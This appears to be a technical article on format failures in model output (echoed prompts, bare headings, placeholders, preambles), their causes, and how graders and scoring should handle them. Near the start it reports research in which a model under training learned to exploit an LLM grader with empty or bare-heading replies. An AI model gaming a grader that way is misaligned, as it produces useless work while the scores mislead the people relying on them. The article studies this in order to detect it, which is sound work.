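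The results also weaken the advice to leave the question out of the grader's prompt. Lyu and colleagues left it out, and Qwen2.5 7B still accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of the problems. In the 2025 study, the same model, also without the question, accepted it on 12.1% of MATH problems. The problems and the rest of the prompt differed, so the wording of a grader's prompt may matter as much as whether it includes the question.

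Training a grader can also make it easier to fool. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check maths answers. It became more accurate than the original model, but a model in training learned to exploit it with empty replies. When Lyu and colleagues tested both graders, the trained one accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, though the prompts were not identical. Another small grader, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 replies on at most 0.4% of problems. Huang and colleagues attribute this robustness to xVerify giving a verdict without writing out any reasoning. But the general-purpose graders in the 2025 study also had to answer only "YES" or "NO", so xVerify's robustness may be due more to its training.

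The damage from a grader's flaw depends on how often the grader receives the kind of reply it misjudges. If 1% of replies are bare headings and the grader accepts 67% of them, 0.67% of all replies pass wrongly. Such replies can be much rarer than 1%. Before Lyu and colleagues deliberately taught their small model to produce them, only 19 of its 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 types.

Training makes a failure more common if the grader rewards it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit its grader, the first exploit was the reply with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it and how often the grader accepted it. The reply with the highest acceptance rate was the first exploit in only six of those runs.

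### Testing a grader with control items

These figures all come from tasks with a reference answer. A product description has none, so the shop can't assume that its own grader makes the same errors at the same rates. It can measure the grader's error rates by adding *control items*, replies whose correct verdict it already knows, to the replies being graded.

| Control item | Example for the kettle | Correct verdict |
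|---|---|---|
| Empty reply | A single space | Reject |
| Bare heading | "Product Description: 1.7-Litre Brushed-Steel Kettle" | Reject |
| The prompt itself | The instructions and the list of facts | Reject |
| Placeholder | "[Insert description here]" | Reject |
| Talk about the content | The 55-word reply at the start of this section | Reject |
| Good description | One that a person has read and approved | Accept |

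Without the good descriptions, a grader that rejected everything would get a perfect result. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, accepted empty replies less often than any other model in its family, but its kappa with human judges was only 0.10.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Make about 100 items of each kind from 100 different products. Repeating one heading 100 times would mostly test the same decision over and over.
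2. Add real failures from the saved raw replies, since a model may fail in ways that nobody thought to write down.
3. Shuffle the items among the ordinary replies without marking them, and use the same model, prompt and settings for all of them.
4. Count how many items of each kind the grader accepts, and leave the control items out of the final scores.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the grader's model or prompt.

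If the grader gives a score instead of a verdict, the shop can count a failure as accepted when its score reaches the pass mark. If the grader compares two replies, the shop can pair each failure with a good description and count how often the failure wins.

The test results belong next to the grader's scores. A report might state that the grader accepted 0 of 100 empty replies, 3 of 100 bare headings, 41 of 100 copies of the prompt and 12 of 100 placeholders, and that it rejected 4 of 100 good descriptions. By the 3/*n* rule, the true acceptance rate for empty replies could be as high as about 3%. The 41 accepted copies of the prompt are a reason to add a rule-based check for repeated prompts before grading.

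Huang and colleagues also built a combined grader in which rules first look for a match with the reference answer and a model reviews whatever they reject. An empty reply never matches, so it always reaches the model, the part that can be fooled. The shop's rules should instead reject empty replies and bare headings before they reach the model.

If the shop rewrites the grader's prompt to fix an error, it should check that the new version doesn't cause others. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, checked revisions to its own detector by inspecting refusals and remarks about the task as separate groups. The researchers accepted a revision only if it improved the labels in those groups without worsening the results on ordinary control cases.

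Finally, the grader's own replies can fail. In the aphasia study, DeepSeek returned four empty verdicts out of 294, each after more than 65,000 tokens of reasoning. Lyu and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as rejections, which didn't affect the two 2026 graders because all their verdicts were readable. A less reliable grader would look stricter than it is under that rule, so unreadable verdicts should be counted separately.

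## Finding the cause in the model, the prompt or the serving software

A detector can identify a reply as a bare heading, but it can't identify the cause. The model may have learned to stop after the heading, poor compression may have damaged the model's file, or the reply may have reached a token limit. A clearer prompt might change learned behavior, but it can't repair a damaged file or raise the token limit.

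### Assistant-style openings

Of these failures, preambles have the clearest origin in training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared *base models*, which have had no instruction tuning, with tuned versions of the same models. They recorded a tuned model's answers to 1,000 requests. At every token, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

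The base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B had the same first choice of token 77.7% of the time, and the tuned model's choice was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, including "Thank", "Of course", "Great" (as in "Great question") and "Here are some", and some invited the user to ask more. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank quickly after the first few tokens.

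Instruction tuning therefore makes typical preambles and closing offers more likely. It probably also explains why they sometimes appear despite an instruction such as "Return only the description", but Lin and colleagues did not test that, and their models are now old.

The small share of changed tokens understates the effect of tuning, because the base model was always given the tuned model's answer so far when predicting each token. Even a base model answers the question after an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". A few early tokens can determine the form of a whole reply, which is also why prefilling works.

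Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found further signs that tuned models depend on learned patterns when they repeated their test of banned words and punctuation marks on the base versions of three models. The bans lowered the tuned models' ratings by 17% to 48%. They lowered the ratings of the base versions of Llama and Mistral by only 7.5% and 11.2%, and raised the rating of the base version of Qwen by 7.1%. The researchers conclude that tuning teaches a narrow set of response patterns, and that a model gives a minimal reply when a ban blocks the words those patterns need. The base models' ratings may also have had less room to fall, if their replies were less thorough to begin with.

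### What the training answers have in common

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on 1,030 answers without the accompanying requests. A language model then compared the trained model's replies with those of a normally tuned model. The model trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the base model won 2.4% against the same tuned model. Base models apparently learn much about which answer belongs to which request before tuning, so much of what tuning adds is the general form of an answer.

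The form of the training answers can include unwanted habits. Just under 10% of the answers began by rephrasing the request, which may plausibly cause partial prompt echoes, though Hewitt and colleagues did not count echoes. In another experiment, they trained a model only on school maths problems, whose answers all end with four hash signs and a number. The model could then answer ordinary questions, but it still tended to end its answers with hash signs and a number, a format failure that came directly from the training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore read the first and last lines of the training examples.

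A model also has to learn when to stop. Hewitt and colleagues improved the untrained Llama model with three hand-written rules that slowly raise the probability of ending the reply, penalise repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 words. The rules raised its win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%, but only to 10.4% without the rule about ending. A label-only output may occur because the model ends its turn too early, but no experiment here tests this directly.

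### Why models copy the prompt

Lin and colleagues note that base models tend to repeat a question or invent more questions instead of answering. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) still found prompt echoes in six small instruction-tuned models, although tuning should remove this habit. They counted a reply as a full echo if it began with the whole prompt, and as a partial echo if it began with at least 40% of the prompt's tokens.

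The researchers used 768 unusual prompts to get enough echoes to study. Half were model-written texts that had already caused some copying. The other half came from chains in which a model was given its own last reply as a new prompt ten times in a row. These prompts often read like an assistant's remarks and contained no request. Most models echoed fewer than 3% of them at the normal temperature of 1 (temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token). Because the prompts were unusual, these rates don't measure how often ordinary prompts fail.

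Lowering the temperature usually made echoes more common, so random sampling alone doesn't explain them. On the prompts from the chains, SmolLM2 1.7B echoed 2.27% of the time at temperature 1 and 12.5% at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token.

A model contains many *attention heads*, components that use earlier tokens to help predict the next one. Some of them, called *induction heads*, detect when the current words have occurred before and make the token that followed them more likely. To look for the mechanism, Okulska and colleagues then switched off the 16 strongest induction heads in each model and, separately, 16 random heads. The table shows the number of echoes among 15,360 replies per model.

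| Model | All heads on | 16 copying heads off | 16 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 764 | 0 | 715 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 302 | 6 | 226 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 109 | 0 | 86 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 2 | 43 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 53 | 2 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 10 | 0 | 5 |

This is strong evidence that the copying heads produce the echo in these models. It isn't a practical fix, because models probably need the same heads to learn from examples in a prompt.

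A few copied words can be enough to make a model repeat its prompt. When researchers forced Gemma's replies to begin with the first two tokens of a prompt that had not caused an echo before, it echoed the prompt 16.1% of the time, and with five tokens, 39.9%. In the kettle example, a preamble that starts by restating the request could have the same effect, though nobody has tested this with natural preambles.

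Memorised training text seems to matter less. For the OLMo models, the first five words of an echoed prompt appeared in the instruction-tuning data 32.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% for prompts that caused no echo. The gap was smaller for SmolLM2, at 26.3% compared with 18.0%. Sharing five words is also weak evidence that a model has memorised a text.

### Prompt tokens in the training loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next tokens a low probability. Developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to write the reply rather than the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, warns that including the prompt can lead a model to memorise prompts.

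Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, questioned this practice by giving the two parts separate weights:

$$L = -\frac{\lambda_p \sum \log P(\text{prompt tokens}) + \lambda_r \sum \log P(\text{reply tokens})}{\text{number of tokens with a non-zero weight}}$$

The usual method sets $\lambda_p$ to 0 and $\lambda_r$ to 1. In a study of 525 models trained with different weights, the best weights improved average benchmark scores by about 6.6% over the usual method. Some of this gain must come from choosing the best of 35 settings after seeing the scores.

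Chatterjee and colleagues' measurements of probability are more relevant to echoes. Giving prompts no weight in training made them less likely than they had been in the base model, while giving them some weight generally made them more likely. Training on prompts might therefore make echoes more common, but Chatterjee and colleagues did not count echoes. They measured the probability of a prompt in the user's turn, whereas an echo occurs in the assistant's turn.

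The closest direct test of whether including the prompt in the training loss makes a model repeat it involves speech. *BanglaBox* (2026) describes a model that reads Bangla text aloud in the voice of a sample recording, which serves as its prompt. When the researchers included the recording in the training loss, the model began to repeat the first 1.5 to 2 seconds of it before reading the text. An otherwise identical version trained without the recording in the loss never did this. The result makes the same link plausible for text models, but it comes from a single training run on a very different kind of model.

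Making a model pay more attention to its instructions can cause it to write about them in its output. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), researchers modified Qwen2.5 1.5B to give more attention to an instruction to answer only in French. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. In a separate test, the share of texts that discussed the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The software did not let the model stop early in that test, and much of the extra text was filler after a story had ended.

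### Earlier replies as a pattern

Earlier turns in a conversation can also lead a model to use the wrong format. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) told 13 models to answer every question in a certain way, such as with "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant appeared to have answered "EU", and asked one more question.

With fixed answers like these, the models followed the instruction only 27% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B did so 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. The average rose to 43% when the task required a full reply, such as a translation into Russian after a series of translations into French. Follow-up tests on three models suggest that the improvement comes from varied replies. Instruction-following was about as fragile when the models sorted questions into "science" and "humanities" as when they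 repeated a fixed word, even though sorting required them to read each question.

Written reasoning helped but did not solve the problem. It raised the rate for full replies from 57% to 92% in GPT-5.2 and the rate for fixed answers from 2% to 68% in Hermes 4 70B. Hermes sometimes worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then copied the pattern anyway.

Camassa and Shiller did not test preambles or bare headings. But if the shop wrote all its descriptions in one long conversation, an early "Sure!" could plausibly encourage more preambles. The effect might be weaker than in the study, where the instruction appeared only once, before all the misleading turns. Starting a new conversation for each product avoids the risk.

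The evidence for causes in training and in the prompt varies across the four failures:

| Failure | Shown in experiments | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt echo | Copying heads carry out most echoes in six small models | Including prompts in the training loss makes text models echo more |
| Label-only output | A grader that rewards bare openings can train a model to produce little else | Ordinary tuning leads some models to end their turn too early |
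| Placeholder text | Models sometimes copy an empty slot from the prompt | Blank forms and letters in the training data make placeholders more likely |
| Preamble or closing offer | Instruction tuning makes typical opening words and invitations more likely | Learned habits or earlier replies outweigh an instruction to leave them out |

### Compressed model files that don't work

The same failures can come from how someone packaged or connected a model. People who run open models on their own computers usually download a copy compressed by *quantization*, which stores each of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in fewer bits, typically 2 to 8 instead of 16. This makes the file smaller, but the rounding makes the model less accurate.

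On 12 August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 such files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. They were all the files in 15 families of models that could write code, had a stated precision and were no larger than 8 gigabytes. Fourteen were uncompressed copies. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 easy programming tasks, then gave the full set of 164 tasks to files that solved at most two, if less compressed versions of the same model did much better.

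Seven files (2.3%) were non-functional. Six of them solved none of the 164 tasks, and the other solved six tasks. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5 mini. All seven were among the 48 most heavily compressed files of models with at most 4 billion parameters, a failure rate of 14.6% for that group.

None of these files caused a crash or a refusal. One version of Qwen produced strings of unrelated words until it reached the token limit, which would be easy to notice. Another was asked for a function that measures the length of a text. It wrote a fluent preamble, the function's name and inputs, and a description of what the function should do, but not the function itself. This is close to a label-only output, and someone who saw only the reply might well blame the model or the prompt.

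To find the cause, Patodiya compressed the original Qwen and Phi models again, using the method the library seemed to have used. The four new Qwen files matched the library's copies in every stored weight and gave identical answers on all 15 tasks. The Phi file also matched once Patodiya copied the library's mix of precisions. The failures therefore came from a compression method that did not work for these models, not from corrupted files.

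The missing step was *calibration*, in which the software runs sample text through a model before compressing it and records which weights affect the output most. The software can then round in a way that protects those weights. With the same weights, software and level of compression, calibration raised the number of tasks solved by three of the Qwen files from 0 to between 76 and 113 out of 164. A less compressed, uncalibrated version solved 132. The fourth Qwen file never solved more than 30, and the best calibrated Phi file solved 37. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, so the cause of their failure is still unknown.

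The compression method alone doesn't predict which model files will fail, so the only safe course is to test each one. The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved at least 13 of the 15 easy tasks with the same uncalibrated compression that ruined the 3B model.

Simple checks for long repetitions and cut-off replies caught four of the seven failing files and also flagged six others. They missed the file that wrote a preamble and no function, because its replies were short and not repetitive. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, worked better. On ordinary English text, the five rebuilt files had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of the uncompressed models, while two versions with 4-bit compression stayed within about 5% of the uncompressed models. But Patodiya chose the perplexity threshold after seeing the results and did not measure how many good files it would reject.

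Running the 15 tasks took about 30 seconds per file. Patodiya rechecked 66 files that had passed and found none that were non-functional. A shop that runs its own model could run a similar test with 15 products for which it already has good descriptions.

### A missing or wrong chat template

Patodiya also tested 22 files that volunteers had uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Two of them, both versions of DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, solved only 5 and 6 of the 15 easy tasks, while the Ollama library's versions solved 14. The two files had no chat template, so the software used a generic one whose markers differed from those in the model's documentation.

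In 28 of the 30 answers from the two files, the model answered and then continued the conversation by itself, inventing more chat turns. This is probably because the unfamiliar markers didn't clearly show where its turn should end. On the full set of tasks, 87% of replies from one file and 96% from the other reached the 768-token limit.

Using the right template raised the number of solved tasks from 16 to 98 for one file and from 18 to 101 for the other, with no change to the files themselves. Raising the token limit would only have given the model room to invent more turns.

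A missing chat template can go unnoticed because the software doesn't necessarily report an error. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model that learned a plain format with headings for the instruction and the response. The model's files contain no chat template, so a developer who calls the usual formatting function gets the wrong format by default. The headings must also match the Portuguese ones in the training data exactly.

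*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* collected 256,000 texts from 16 tuned models by giving them short openings such as "Actually," without any template. Long repeated passages appeared in 6.8% of the texts overall, ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. More than 96% of these repetitions continued until the token limit.

Some of the repeated text was closing offers and other pleasantries, and phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in more than a quarter of the repetitive texts from Qwen and GPT-OSS. When the researchers used a template with similar openings, the models often replied with a short question about what the user wanted. The 6.8% figure doesn't measure the damage from leaving out a template in normal use, because the openings contained no task.

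The standard chat template does not always give the best results either. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 maths questions each, with one worked example in the prompt, and every model was less accurate with the template than without it. The example may already have shown the models what to write, and the study did not measure output-format failures. Still, the result is a good reason to test a template on the actual task.

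### Prompts that the software adds to the reply

An apparent prompt echo may come from the software. The text-generation function in Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, returns the prompt and the new text together by default. This is useful for continuing a story, but the shop's program would paste the whole kettle prompt into the product page before the description.

The library's developers added a setting called `return_full_text` to turn this off. *Adding a new `return_full_text` parameter to TextGenerationPipeline*, the note on the change, explains that callers otherwise need an extra step to remove the prompt. Other software can inherit this default. An example in the documentation for LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, shows a reply that begins with the developer's instruction, "You're a helpful assistant", and a marker from the chat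 template.

Including the prompt in the output can also distort an evaluation. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI systems, warns customers that this may cause its software to misclassify replies. For instance, if the prompt contains a harmful request, a grader could classify that request as the model's answer. Mindgard recommends setting `return_full_text` to false or removing the prompt from the output before the test.

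This fault is usually easy to tell from a real echo. The software adds the prompt to every reply, word for word, often with markers from the chat template. A model echoes only some of the time, and the text it copies counts towards the number of generated tokens. If a reply contains the kettle prompt and an 83-word description but the model generated only enough tokens for the description, the software added the prompt.

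### Token limits used up by reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models says that the hidden reasoning tokens count towards the output limit, and that a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. If the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for the tokens but may receive no visible text. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens at first, then adjusting the limit once the developer knows how many a task needs. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol.

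A limit of 300 tokens is enough for a 100-word description only if the reasoning leaves room for it. If the reasoning takes all 300, the reply is blank. If it takes 285, there may be enough room for "Product Description: 1.7-Litre Brushed-Steel Kettle", which looks the same as a reply the model chose to end after the label. The *stop reason*, a field that records why the reply ended, can distinguish a cut-off reply from a label-only one. In OpenAI's current interface, a cut-off reply should have the status "incomplete" and the reason "max_output_tokens".

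In *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes replies that contained reasoning but no message, although the status correctly showed that they had reached the limit. In another post, *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user reports setting a limit of 200 tokens and receiving a cut-off reply that the service had marked as complete.

The token count is therefore worth checking as well as the stop reason. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer saw no text and eventually noticed that every failed reply had used exactly 2,048 tokens, which turned out to be a default limit.

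### Changing one thing at a time

The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The shop should choose some prompts that fail and some that work, change one thing at a time, and stop when a change removes the failure.

| Step | What to do | What points to a cause here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw response | Read the reply as the service returned it, before the shop's own program changes it | The description is there, but the shop's program lost it or mixed it with other text |
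| 2. Token count and stop reason | Compare the number of generated tokens, including reasoning, with the limit | The count equals the limit, or nearly all the tokens went on reasoning |
| 3. Chat template | Compare the exact text sent to the model with the format in its documentation | The failures disappear with the documented template |
| 4. Model file or provider | Run the same model from a less compressed file or through another provider | Only one file or provider produces the failures |
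| 5. Prompt wording | Start a new conversation, then change one instruction or example | One sentence, example or earlier reply triggers the failures |
| 6. Model | Run the same prompts on a different model | The failures stay with the original model |

The first step includes checking the program that judges the replies. A failure that affects every model equally is a good reason to suspect it. Patodiya's scoring software initially failed all 305 files on the same task, although most of their answers contained the standard solution. The checks for that task were slow and had timed out. When Patodiya ran them one at a time, 275 files passed.

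Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic apply the chat template on their own servers, so customers can't inspect the final text the model receives. They can still check that each message has the right role and that no old replies remain in the conversation.

The result of the fourth step depends on which files the shop compares. In the first version of the study, Patodiya compared the failing Qwen and Phi files with another distributor's working copies and concluded that the library had converted the models incorrectly. But only the working copies were calibrated, so the files differed in how they were made as well as who made them. Two downloads with different names may also be the same file. The failing Phi file was identical to two files that Hugging Face users had uploaded under unrelated names.

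Prompt changes come late, and are the easiest to misread, because a new wording can make a failure rarer without removing its cause. Some prompts include instructions to write the text that the shop is trying to prevent. For example, OpenAI's guide suggests that applications where speed matters ask the model for a short preamble before it continues reasoning, so that users see something sooner. A developer who copied that advice from a chat product into the shop's prompt would get a preamble on every page.

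At every step, the shop needs enough replies to tell a real improvement from luck. If the failure rate is 10%, a batch of 20 replies will contain no failures 12% of the time even if the change did nothing. A failure rate of 1% requires about 300 replies by the 3/*n* rule, so the shop should start with the prompts that fail most often.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a single failure easier to reproduce. Patodiya ran 15 files through the same 15 tasks at temperature 0 on two computers with the same kind of graphics card, and all 225 answers matched between the two. But the small models in Okulska and colleagues' study often echoed more at low temperatures, so a failure rate measured at 0 may not match the rate on the live site. The shop can use temperature 0 to trace a particular failure, then return to its normal setting to check that the fix works.

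## Repairing, retrying, excluding or counting as failed

A few bad replies usually remain even after a team fixes the cause of a failure. The team can repair them, ask the model again, leave them out of its statistics or count them as failed. Each choice can give a different score for the same model.

| Treatment | What happens to a bad reply | What the score then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A program removes the extra text and keeps the content | The model together with the repair program |
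| Retry | The program asks again, up to a fixed number of times | The model with several attempts |
| Exclude | The reply drops out of the calculation | The model on the occasions when its reply was usable |
| Count as failed | The reply scores zero | What a user receives if nothing corrects the reply |

Excluding bad replies is an attempt to measure what a model can do, which may be what a researcher wants to know. The shop wants to know what its customers will see. Counting bad replies as failed shows this, as does a score after repairs or retries if the live website repairs and retries in the same way.

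### Two scores for one model

Let $v$ be the validity rate and $a$ the accuracy among valid replies. Counting failures as wrong gives a score of $v \times a$, and excluding them gives $a$. The choice can reverse the order of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Validity rate, $v$ | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Score with failures excluded, $a$ | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Score with failures counted as wrong, $va$ | 0.76 | 0.72 |
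| Score if every failed reply had been right, $va + (1 - v)$ | 0.81 | 0.92 |

If the shop has to use the replies as they arrive, it should choose model A, which gives 76 good pages out of 100, compared with 72 for model B. If it can fix some of model B's failures, the answer may change. Model B would match model A if 84.4% of its replies were valid (0.76/0.90), as long as the fixed replies are as accurate as the others.

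The last two rows give the lower and upper limits on each model's accuracy. Nobody knows whether the failed replies would have been right in a usable form, so model A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.81 and model B's anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92. Because the ranges overlap, this test can't show which model is more able. The width of each range is the failure rate, so readers can't work out the range unless the comparison states that rate.

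Korde and Resnik (2025), in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, nearly mistook a change in $v$ for a change in ability. They repeated an older test in which a model decides whether an indirect answer, such as "I have an exam tomorrow" in reply to a dinner invitation, means yes or no. Cohere's Command R+ averaged 79.8% without worked examples. An earlier Cohere model had scored 60.2% in the original test, so Cohere's models seemed to have improved.

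But Korde and Resnik had also changed three of the six prompts, from "Finish the following text:" to "Finish the following text with yes or no:". When they restored the original wording, at most 2.5% of Command R+'s replies to those three prompts contained a usable answer, and its accuracy was between 0.8% and 1.5%. With the four extra words, every reply was usable and accuracy was about 79%.

They also tried the original wording with one worked example. With the three prompts, 83.0%, 87.2% and 90.8% of replies were usable, and accuracy was 62.3%, 65.2% and 66.0%. Dividing accuracy by the usable share gives an accuracy of 73% to 75% among usable replies, fairly close to the model's 78% or 79% with one example and the clearer wording. In this case, excluding the failures would have better reflected the model's ability, while counting them shows how often a program using the original prompts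 would have received a correct, usable answer.

### Repairing a reply

A repair program should only remove text. If it replaces "[wattage]" in the kettle description with a figure from the shop's records, the customer gets a correct page, but the model shouldn't get credit for it.

*Exploring the Impact of the Output Format on the Evaluation* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repair can change a score. Eleven open models released in 2023 each translated 3,820 programs from one programming language into another, and the researchers ran the translations to see whether they worked. A compiler rejects a file that contains an English explanation, so a correct translation failed if it had a preamble.

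According to the abstract, between 26.4% and 73.7% of the translations needed cleaning up. In the detailed results, the share is 40.5% for one prompt and 73.6% for another. Since 26.4% is the share of replies to the second prompt that needed no cleaning, the abstract's lower figure is probably a mistake.

The second prompt told the models to respond with code only, but 59.3% of the replies to it contained extra text, compared with 32.7% for the first prompt, which made no such request. Among other differences, the first prompt ended with a label such as "Python Code:", which may have led the models to begin with code.

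To repair the replies, Macedo and colleagues used a pattern that extracts the first block of text between code fences. They also wrote a new prompt that asked for the code inside a fence and opened the fence for the model. The table shows the share of translations that worked for four of the models and the average for all eleven.

| Model | No repair | Same replies, repaired | New prompt and repair |
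|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 18.5% | 0% | 38.1% |
| Magicoder-S-CL 7B | 0% | 43.1% | 43.3% |
| WizardCoder Python 34B | 0% | 15.4% | 43.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3% | 35.6% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 4.9% | 21.0% | 31.9% |

Without repair, CodeLlama 13B scored highest of the eleven models, and WizardCoder Python 34B was among three that scored zero. With the new prompt and repair, WizardCoder scored highest. Macedo and colleagues report that measured accuracy rose as much as sixfold, but this increase includes the effect of the new prompt. Repairing the same replies raised the average about fourfold.

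Repair also discarded good code. CodeLlama 13B rarely used code fences with the old prompt, so the extraction pattern matched nothing and the model's score fell from 18.5% to zero. Mixtral's score fell sharply with the new prompt, which had already opened a fence. Instead of continuing with code, Mixtral wrote a preamble and then opened its own fence, so the pattern extracted the preamble and discarded the code.

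A repair program can avoid the CodeLlama problem by testing the raw reply first and applying the pattern only if it fails. The Mixtral problem is harder to notice, because the pattern still matched 60.4% of that model's replies. In a sample of 440 replies from all the models, the pattern matched 95.5%, but only 92.7% yielded code. Someone should therefore read a few repaired replies from every model.

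These models are now outdated, and their failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Repair is still needed, though. In Verma's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 put every first attempt inside code fences.

### Extracting an answer from a longer reply

In a multiple-choice test, the repair program has to find one letter in a reply that may run to several paragraphs. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of program with human readers. One used a list of 18 patterns such as "Answer: A". The other was xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Four people read 1,000 replies from five small models and recorded which letter the model chose or that it gave no valid answer.

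The table shows agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. The xFinder figures are for the larger of its two versions.

| What the prompt asked for | Patterns and people | xFinder and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer in a fixed format | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| An answer in any form | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Reasoning, then an answer in a fixed format | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

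Both programs did worse as the replies became freer or longer, while the human readers still agreed almost perfectly. So the choice of program matters most for models that explain their answers, and their scores will be too low if the pattern misses those answers.

A trained extractor tends to make the opposite mistake of finding an answer where there is none. xFinder did this in most cases where it disagreed with the human readers. One reply contained an argument that most Venus figurines come from Europe but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". Molfese and colleagues used another model to generate many replies of this kind. xFinder could return "[No valid answer]", but did so for only 1.3% of the replies whose conclusion contradicted their reasoning and 3.3% of those that supported several answers.

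The first of these figures looks worse than it is. A reply that ends with "Answer: B. Africa" gives the user an answer, so it is better to treat the contradiction as a content error. A reply that declares A, B, C and D correct in turn has not made a choice, so any option an extractor picks from it is arbitrary.

Guessing can raise a score, because a random letter is right a quarter of the time on questions with four options. If an extractor guessed a letter for every failed reply, model A would rise from 0.76 to about 0.77 and model B from 0.72 to 0.77, almost closing the gap between them. The gain could be larger, because Molfese and colleagues also found that extractors may answer a question from their own knowledge when they can't find the model's answer.

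### Asking again

A bare heading contains nothing to repair, so the shop's program has to ask again. If each attempt has the same chance $v$ of being valid and the attempts are independent, the share of products with a usable description after $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - v)^k$$

With up to four attempts per product, model B's success rate is 99.8%. Readers of a report that gave only this figure would not learn that one reply in five fails. The shop would still pay for the failed replies, making an average of 1.25 requests per product.

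Attempts are often not independent. Suppose model B always fails on the same fifth of the products. Four attempts then leave the validity rate at 80%, and the average rises to 1.6 requests per product. The shop can check whether this is happening by counting how often a second attempt succeeds. At temperature 0, a model will usually give the same bad reply to the same prompt, so the program has to change something in the request. Verma's program, for example, included the error message in each new request.

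Retries also change the comparison between models. If model B's failures don't depend on the product, retries bring its score close to 0.90, well ahead of model A, which can't get much above 0.80. That comparison is fair for a shop that retries on its live site, provided both models got retries.

The program should retry only when a reply fails the format check. If it also retries when a grader rejects the content, the model gets several chances to answer correctly, and its score can no longer be compared with scores from single attempts. A report on a system with retries should state the percentage of replies that pass the format check on the first attempt, the percentage that pass after all retries, and the maximum number of attempts.

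### Leaving replies out

Excluding failures gives a fair estimate of ability only if they are equally likely on easy and hard items. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and a model would get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Now suppose it returns a bare heading for 20 of the hard questions. Of the 80 usable replies, 45 easy and 15 hard ones are right, so its measured accuracy is 75%, five points too high. Counting the failures as wrong gives 60%, which is ten points too low as an estimate of ability but correctly measures how often a user gets a right answer.

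This pattern is plausible in practice, given that Zhang and colleagues found verbose replies to be less accurate on average.

A common remedy is to compare the models only on items for which they all gave a usable reply. Every model is then scored on the same questions, but one unreliable model's failures can determine which questions remain. If ten models each fail on a different 5% of the items, half the test is lost.

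In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) excluded every passage on which any of eight language models had given a verbose reply, which removed less than 13% of the total. The models had translated the passages for WMT 2024, an annual translation contest. The researchers classed a reply as verbose if the model refused to translate, offered several translations or added comments, and they used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find such replies.

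Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most verbose model and gained the most from the removal. On an automatic measure of translation errors, it was in the top group in two of the eight languages before the removal and in six afterward. In Ukrainian it rose from fifth place to first. It also rose in the human annotators' scores, from the second group to the first in German and from the third to the second in Spanish.

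Briakou and colleagues conclude that ordinary scoring is unfair to verbose models. This is reasonable as a judgment about translation skill, because a measure designed for one translation can't fairly score three alternatives with notes. But the original ranking was more useful to a developer whose program needed a single translation, because the program couldn't have used either the alternatives or a refusal.

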